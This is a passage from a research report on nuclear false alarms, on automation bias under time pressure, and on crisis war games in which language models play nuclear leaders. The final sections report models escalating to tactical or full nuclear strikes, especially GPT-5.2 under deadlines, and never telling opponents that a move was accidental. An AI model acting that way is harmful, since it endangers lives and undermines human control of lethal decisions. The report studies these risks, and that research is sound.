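| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
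| 4 | With the screen clear again, crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
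| 29 | NORAD formally reports no threat |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

In his follow-up memo, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Harold Brown told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed.

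Hart and Goldwater explain the higher-level conference that the Pentagon called at minute 24 as a way of closing the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous. He thinks the officers followed their checklists when they should have used their judgment and stopped, and the checklist had no entry for a machine they did not trust. Pacific Command's aircraft took off 23 minutes after NORAD's first all-clear. More time did not make the response calmer here, because the procedures kept adding steps.

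Three days later it happened again. NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to find the fault and had added a software check for the error, but the check failed. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and two minutes later bomber crews were starting their engines. The conference ended after four minutes, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17. Its duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost.

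The repairs were fairly simple. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) recounts that NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added a display of its outgoing messages. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) The command posts opened a permanent telephone link. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's data should be compared with the direct sensor data before the bombers were alerted.

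Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. The GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 its witnesses told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right. Bomber crews who have started their engines still need many more orders before they attack, but the other side might see the bombers and respond.

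### How often it happened

Hart and Goldwater also published the fullest count for these eighteen months.

| Conferences held | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Such figures are counts of conferences, though people often quote them as numbers of false alarms. The routine conferences came after a sensor had picked up something real, such as a natural heat source resembling a rocket, or after a change in how the sensors were set up. Officers met about a possible threat every five days or so in 1979 and more than twice a week in early 1980. The missile display figures leave out computer faults like those of May and June 1980. NORAD had kept no record of such faults and guessed that they happened two or three times a year.

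The GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places the incident below that level, so there were probably only four such conferences.

Two of the four alarms began with real objects in the sky. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Odom, who was on the call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise. Odom noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area one of them might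 hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

Nobody can reconstruct the Soviet cases to the minute. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents were available.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet warning satellites registered a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it registered more, five in all according to Physics Today, and raised the alarm to "missile attack". The alarm went up the chain of command automatically and seems to have reached the General Staff. The crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's picture did not confirm the launches, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans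 would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and he distrusted a system that had entered service only nine months earlier. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. A commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Popular retellings such as *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) give Petrov much of the credit for preventing a nuclear war. Podvig praises his judgment but thinks the danger was smaller. Several command centres stood between Petrov and a decision, and there is no evidence that anyone in them believed the alarm. Soviet plans also called for retaliating only after the first strikes had landed. On a warning alone, the leadership could at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and would then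 have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's case is persuasive, although it rests on how the system was meant to work, and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

People disagree even more about what happened on 25 January 1995. That morning, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket towards the North Pole to study the upper atmosphere. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much bigger than any previously launched from that site.

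The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", a terminal linking him to the military leadership, during the incident. Podvig doubts this because no knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. It is therefore uncertain whether Yeltsin used any of the available time. Podvig gives no figure for how long the doubt about the launch lasted and does not say what ended it. Even if Yeltsin's story is true, the procedure allowed him to give only the preliminary command.

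Both cases ended safely in large part because of the decision not to launch on warning. That may have changed. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that practice has changed less than the text.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

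Nobody died in the four nuclear alarms, but automated identification and short deadlines caused deaths in the Iraq war of 2003. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, uses a computer to classify the objects its radar tracks. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot.

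The British Ministry of Defence published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. Their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which cut them off from the wider air picture. The classification rules covered many kinds of missile, not just those Iraq might have. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The investigators thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

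The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, even a system with a very low error rate would eventually hit a friendly aircraft, as in the Bayes example. The board wanted operators to have more control.

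The Tornado shootdown is more direct evidence for Fausto's argument than any of the nuclear cases, because the official inquiry linked the deaths to a decision made too soon. The Patriot battery had a human in the loop throughout. Its crew had less time than the officers of November 1979, but it lacked the independent sensors that let those officers find their first anomalies in less than a minute. An air-defence crew may also fire in its own defence without asking anyone, whereas a nuclear launch needs decisions from people far above the operators.

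### Would AI have done better?

All of these systems ran on much older software than today's AI, so their implications for AI depend on where each error arose. A better classifier could have helped when the software misread a real signal. It might have recognised the falling rocket body in October 1979 or narrowed the predicted impact area in March 1980. It could also have reduced the thousands of routine conferences, but officers were already dismissing those quickly, so this would mainly have reduced their workload.

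An AI classifier might not have prevented Petrov's false alarm, even though this seems the strongest case for AI because the fault lay in how the software interpreted light. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* calls it the "autumn equinox incident", and the system had not been in service for a full autumn. A classifier's training data, drawn from the system's first nine months, might not have included that lighting. If retrained afterwards, the classifier would probably have interpreted the light correctly at the next equinox.

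Lin's "test tape" argument implies that a better classifier would have repeated the error of November 1979. The same applies to a Soviet alarm in January 1978, when the commander of a radar site ran a training scenario for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and officers called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact. In June 1980 the classification was correct, but the device that passed it on was faulty. Software that compared incoming with outgoing data would have caught the fault without AI, and NORAD then installed such software.

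In the Norwegian rocket incident, a classifier working from radar data alone would have detected an unusually large rocket from an unexpected place. A system that matched radar tracks against launch notices could have identified it at once, if someone had entered the notice. Supporters of AI in command systems recommend using it to combine data in this way, and they have a good case here.

The timings are also relevant to Fausto's warning. In November 1979, officers suspected an error within a minute but took nearly six to rule out an attack. Under a procedure that allowed three minutes for assessment, as in the earlier example of faster software, they would have had to brief the president before ruling one out. An AI system that classified the apparent attack faster, without also speeding up the cross-checks, would have removed the time people used to find the mistake.

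The good outcomes of the four alarms are weak evidence that the risk was low. If each alarm had carried a 50 percent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended well one time in 16. The 147 possible threats of 1979 and early 1980 are somewhat better evidence, because if each had carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of avoiding disaster every time would have been only about 5 percent. The real risks were surely far lower, but the reason to think so is the number of further steps required before a launch rather than the record of outcomes. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the American alarms could have gone worse if they had occurred during a serious confrontation with Moscow or coincided with Soviet missile tests.

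Distrust of the machines also protected people. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised a mistake. Harold Brown, however, feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. More accurate software would reduce that danger, but it would also give operators less reason to doubt the next alarm, including one caused by a fault the software cannot detect. In June 1980 officers gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers while their own sensors showed nothing. Podvig asks what they would have done with a polished assessment from an AI system, and points out that a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD did not know how the system had produced the assessment.

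## Experiments and surveys with people

Researchers can use volunteers to partly test Podvig's question about how officers would treat an AI system's assessment. They give people a task along with advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often people follow the advice. Nobody seems to have directly measured how much decision time an AI system gives a leader or takes away. In the existing experiments the researchers set the deadline, so the results address a narrower part of Fausto's argument, which is whether people in a hurry still check a computer's output.

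### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) has the broadest sample, about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They first had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

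Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. They think that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds had both the shorter time limit and a more heavily obscured aircraft, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from having three fewer seconds.

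Switching answers isn't the same as automation bias, because changing a wrong answer is sensible. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would have averaged 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey who had attended university. The figures on advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer.

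| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all rounds analysed) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct (share of all rounds analysed) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task, age, sex and background in AI. Military training may explain the gap, though the experiment can't show that. The researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. The cadets still followed one in every twelve pieces of wrong advice.

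Kahn and colleagues call the behaviour in the last row algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice because a machine produced it, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion looks doubtful. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have played. The 44 percent must therefore include many rounds in which a cadet had already chosen the answer that the AI then recommended, so keeping it showed no distrust.

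The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army that tests its software honestly. In the experiment, however, the advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others. A nuclear warning system would come with a similar assurance, based on tests against simulated attacks.

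### Soldiers and targeting software

Experiments with serving soldiers suggest that distrust of AI can be as strong as overconfidence in it. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used for military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This gap disappeared in a second experiment, where participants saw more of the information behind each recommendation. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is one study with clear limitations.

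The comparison shows which source soldiers preferred, but not how often they would have caught a mistake by either. After Schneier (2026) posted the abstract on his security blog under the title *AI for Military Support*, one reader wondered whether the soldiers had been more careful because researchers were watching. The reader also quoted a passage from the paper about reports that Israeli operators approved some AI-suggested targets in Gaza in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, so behavior in the laboratory and on the battlefield may differ less than it seems.

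Distrust of nuclear warning software is reassuring when the software reports an attack, but dangerous when frightened officers don't believe a correct report that nothing is happening. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The Patriot crew of 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting a system that was wrong.

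AI decision-support software may also have no effect on people's choices. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian officer cadets to operate a simulated remote gun in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who approached friendly troops. Some clips carried labels imitating an AI system that recognises objects, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The cadets knew the labels might be wrong, and they could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. A president couldn't check for a missile in the same way and would have to rely on reports from sensors and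 staff.

Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, which Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) has summarised. He compared crises without AI, with AI as an aid, and with AI authorised to act by itself. Participants who had AI as an aid behaved much as people usually do in a crisis. When the AI could act by itself, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. Fausto would want this hesitation, but requests for more intelligence also take time, which is short in a missile attack.

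*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. The survey measured attitudes, and officers who ask for oversight in a survey may still skip it when a warning comes in. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Neither the Israeli nor the Australian results support this argument, though neither experiment involved nuclear weapons.

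### What a shorter deadline does

Most experiments that vary the time allowed come from civilian work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants made pathology assessments with AI advice, with and without time pressure. Under pressure, a score for how far they moved from their own estimate towards the AI's rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a small but statistically significant change.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes a similar shift among people who compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. They followed the system most when they had the least time. This helped them, because the system was usually right and hurried people did badly without it. They did not accept its mistakes significantly more often under time pressure, but it made too few mistakes for the experiment to test this well. Even with its help, they were less accurate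 than the system would have been alone.

Software doesn't always help people who are short of time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, 45 people searched images of bags for dangerous items, and their accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high. An automated aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 percent. Time pressure increased missed items more than false alarms, whereas Fausto worries about a false alarm, in which a leader sees an attack that isn't there.

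At least one experiment conflicts with the idea that people trust AI more when rushed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), by contrast, people who took longer were more likely to stick with their own judgment, whether or not it was right. But they chose how long to take, so those who took longer may have differed in other ways.

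One possible explanation is the order of events. Someone who has already formed a view can use extra minutes to reconsider it in light of the advice, while someone who sees the advice first can use them to check it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites another experiment in which hurried people answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's recommendation came before they had made up their minds. A military organisation that wanted speed would choose that arrangement, but it would lose the independent first judgment that let officers notice within a minute in November 1979 that something was wrong.

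### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tested how people make decisions under a nuclear deadline, but without AI. From September to December 2021, they put Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington through a virtual-reality crisis called The Nuclear Biscuit, according to Princeton University. The participant plays the president, learns of an incoming attack and has 15 minutes to respond. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021), a reposted newspaper report, quotes Kütt as saying that most people picked one of the three escalatory options and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

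The researchers concluded that a president facing an incoming strike might well not decide rationally. But a test of Fausto's warning would need to show whether people choose differently with 5 minutes or 30, and a 15-minute scenario can't show that.

Weiner then tested how the list of options affected people's decisions. In a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was listed as a choice. When it wasn't mentioned, people could still refuse, but some picked the least deadly strike.

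Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues found a related effect in a scenario about a war with Iran. When they offered a choice between no strike, a strike killing 100,000 civilians and one killing two million, some people who would otherwise have refused to strike chose the smaller strike because it looked good beside the larger one. The published version, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), uses responses from nearly 3,000 Americans and warns against assuming that leaders will decide predictably in a limited war.

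These results apply to any decision-support system that proposes options. Whoever writes the list influences the choice, even though a person formally makes it, and a leader with only a few minutes has little chance to ask what is missing. Weiner proposes giving the option of not launching equal prominence every time. Software could do this more reliably than a nervous adviser if its designers built it to.

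### A war game about weak command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied groups instead of individuals, using a crisis game with 580 players. Schneider told The Record that in her games she generally forms groups of four to six, whose members take roles such as head of state or finance minister and argue over what to do. In this game, some groups learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness, and some could exploit a weakness in their opponent's.

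Schneider and colleagues found that fear of a cyber weakness in their own command system gave players no immediate incentive to fire first. Many analysts had feared that a government in that position would fire before it lost the ability to. Vulnerable players instead tended to become more willing to delegate launch authority to commanders in advance, or to automate the response. Players who could attack the other side's command system were the greater danger, because confidence in that advantage encouraged them to attack the other side's nuclear forces.

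The game therefore gives some support to the idea that governments under threat would give up human control, but the motive was fear of being cut off from their forces and had little to do with speed. The game was also about hacking, and its format suited discussion more than quick decisions. AI could still create the conditions for such fears. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that processing information in a few central places makes a state more efficient but may give an enemy a reason to escalate. Software that combined all warning data in one centre would be a target for this reason.

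### From volunteers to a head of state

No experiment can reproduce the stakes of a nuclear decision. The cadets at West Point, for example, earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. The evidence on how higher stakes affect decisions is mixed. The Israeli soldiers became warier of software when more civilians were at risk. In *Raising the Stakes*, participants took longer when more depended on the answer. Yet they also tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although that difference was not statistically significant.

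Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary people by arguing that low-ranking personnel identify aircraft and that elite judgment matters little for this task. The cadets are probably a better guide to how a warning officer would behave. A president, however, may be closer to the public sample, since presidents rarely have practice reading missile data. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched to match AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people with less confidence in their own judgment also relied more on the AI.

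Most of these experiments probably understate the bias that a good warning system would produce. In the aircraft task, half the advice was wrong, and participants might have sensed it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Procedures work against overreliance on automation, since many people review an American warning before it reaches the president, whereas the volunteers mostly decided alone. Training can reduce overreliance or increase it. West Point teaches cadets to question AI, while the Patriot crew of 2003 had learned to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues warn that an armed force could order its staff to rely on software more than its accuracy justifies, in which case good judgment by individuals would offer little protection.

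A more direct test of Fausto's warning would give trained teams the same false alarm, with and without AI, and vary how many minutes they have to decide. European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* calls for experimental war games on AI and nuclear decisions and lists compressed timelines among the conditions that need study. The network, a group of security specialists, has since run a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information. European Leadership Network (2026) presents the exercise as a prototype meant to provoke reflection, so it can't establish how much AI changes decisions.

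### Forecasts and opinion polls

Without a direct measurement, some researchers have asked experts for probabilities. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' estimate was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these come to about 1 chance in 400 and 1 in 2,000 each year. The estimates cover every route to catastrophe, so it isn't possible to tell from them how much of the risk comes from AI or from hurried decisions.

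A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of nuclear escalation describes how, in March 2022, eight forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. The highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest. Such estimates show what careful people believe, but they can't replace data on how command systems behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project on AI and nuclear risk with the forecasting site Metaculus, whose professional forecasters judge which agreements between states might succeed in reducing that risk.

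Most American adults want human judgment involved in decisions about lethal force. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,200 of them on 6–8 March whether such decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to artificial intelligence systems". Seventy-five percent agreed, 11 percent disagreed and 14 percent were unsure. The next question asked whether it could ever be acceptable for AI weapons to choose when to kill in wartime, with no person taking the final decision. Twenty-nine percent said yes and 57 percent said no. The share who accepted a machine's decision was far larger than the 11 percent who had rejected human judgment in the first question, so the wording affects the answers.

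In a February 2026 survey of 1,976 American adults, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The figure was 81 percent among both Republicans and Democrats. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. The questions were about lethal force in general and did not mention nuclear weapons or ask how much time a person should have to decide.

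## Crises simulated with language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have given the leaders' roles to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Researchers tell a model that it leads or advises a state, describe a crisis, and ask for the next move, either from a list or in the model's own words. In longer simulations, another model plays the rival, a separate program works out what happens, and both models receive the new situation for the next turn. A model's "choice" is only the move named in its output, and the researchers score each move by how far it escalates the conflict.

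Simulated crises can show what a language model recommends when researchers tell it that time is running out, though they can't measure how many minutes a human leader would have. The model's recommendations matter if leaders or their staff take advice from one.

### Two early studies

Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-designed the war game about weak command systems, also worked on the two studies from 2024 that most later work builds on. In the first, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, play eight invented nations. Moves ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly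 and in ways hard to predict. Peaceful moves were still more common than escalation. Violent or nuclear moves were rare, but most of the models made some.

Unlike most such work, the second study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with people. It gave 214 national-security experts and several language models the same two-move war game about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated players' aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or simply state their moves. The models also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. The game had no nuclear moves, so it can't show whether models would use nuclear weapons more readily than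 experts.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), focuses on nuclear crises. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a series of games. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

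Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads, better technology and a cautious leader. Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader who takes risks. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked their actions from 30 descriptions and could not see the score Payne had attached to each.

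| Score | Moves |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military moves |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against the opponent's forces |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear strike on a homeland base; several tactical strikes |
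| 850 and 950 | A threat to destroy cities; a final warning |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that made the higher-scoring move gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Payne also gave any nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally jumping one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that made the move knew that the jump was unintended.

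In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached 450 or higher, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The 95 percent in the headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is a different figure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals. Payne's figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because the range from 450 upwards includes the threats at 850 and 950. He mentions three cases in which a state apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

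Nuclear moves also look more common when measured by the share of games that include them than by their share of all moves. The models made about 650 moves. Excluding the last turn of each game, Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or higher, the range that covers nuclear strikes and the gravest threats. Even if both sides had gone that high in the last turn of every game, such moves would make up only about 11 percent of the total.

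Full-scale nuclear war happened three times in Payne's simulations. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950, but the accident rule raised both moves to 1,000, the level of full-scale nuclear war. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticised how Payne designed and interpreted that rule. The criticism is fair because Payne decided how often accidents would happen, so the number of accidents is not evidence about the models.

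At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, although Payne had suggested in the prompts that they consider doing so, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Fausto raised a similar problem when he said that governments have to follow the behaviour of complex systems as well as the intentions of other states.

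The models also never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear-level move, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whichever model held more territory at the deadline won. The models were told this at the start. The table's win counts exclude games in which a model played itself.

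| Model | Wins without deadline | Wins with deadline | Average move without | Average move with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 reached 450 or higher in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and final turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then chose a tactical strike and won.

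The other two models' moves were about as strong as before. Claude won less often mainly because it lost all three deadline games against GPT-5.2, which it had predicted would stay restrained. "The deadline effect", as King's College London calls it, is therefore a change in one of the three models.

That change probably isn't due to chance. GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. A difference that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

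Payne did not run each scenario both with and without a deadline, however, so GPT-5.2 may have responded to the scenarios as much as to the deadlines. The games without deadlines were about an alliance's credibility or a shift in power between the two states. In one deadline scenario, the prompt included a warning that the opponent might launch within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the prompt included advice to consider all options.

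Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline. He also reports that in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though he had told it in the prompt that survival required striking first. This is the right comparison, but he gives no figures for it. A fuller comparison would be cheap, since a critical essay, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, estimates that the whole tournament cost less than 30 dollars in model fees.

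Even a clean result would address only part of Fausto's warning. Payne counted his deadlines in turns, and the rules he describes set no time limit for a turn, so GPT-5.2 did not have less time to think. It was given the information that the game would end and that a loss would then be final. Restraint keeps options open while another turn remains, but a player who is behind on the last turn of a winner-takes-all game is certain to lose by doing nothing. A leader who fears that the country's missiles will be destroyed in their silos faces similar pressure. Payne's games did not test what happens when a leader has six minutes instead of twelve to check an alarm, because they had no alarms.

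### Other models and other prompts

Studies that set up the task differently found very different rates of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked single questions instead of playing out whole games. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Llama 4 Maverick and four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B. In each of 76 escalation scenarios, the model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The researchers gave each model every prompt five times and shuffled the options.

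Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

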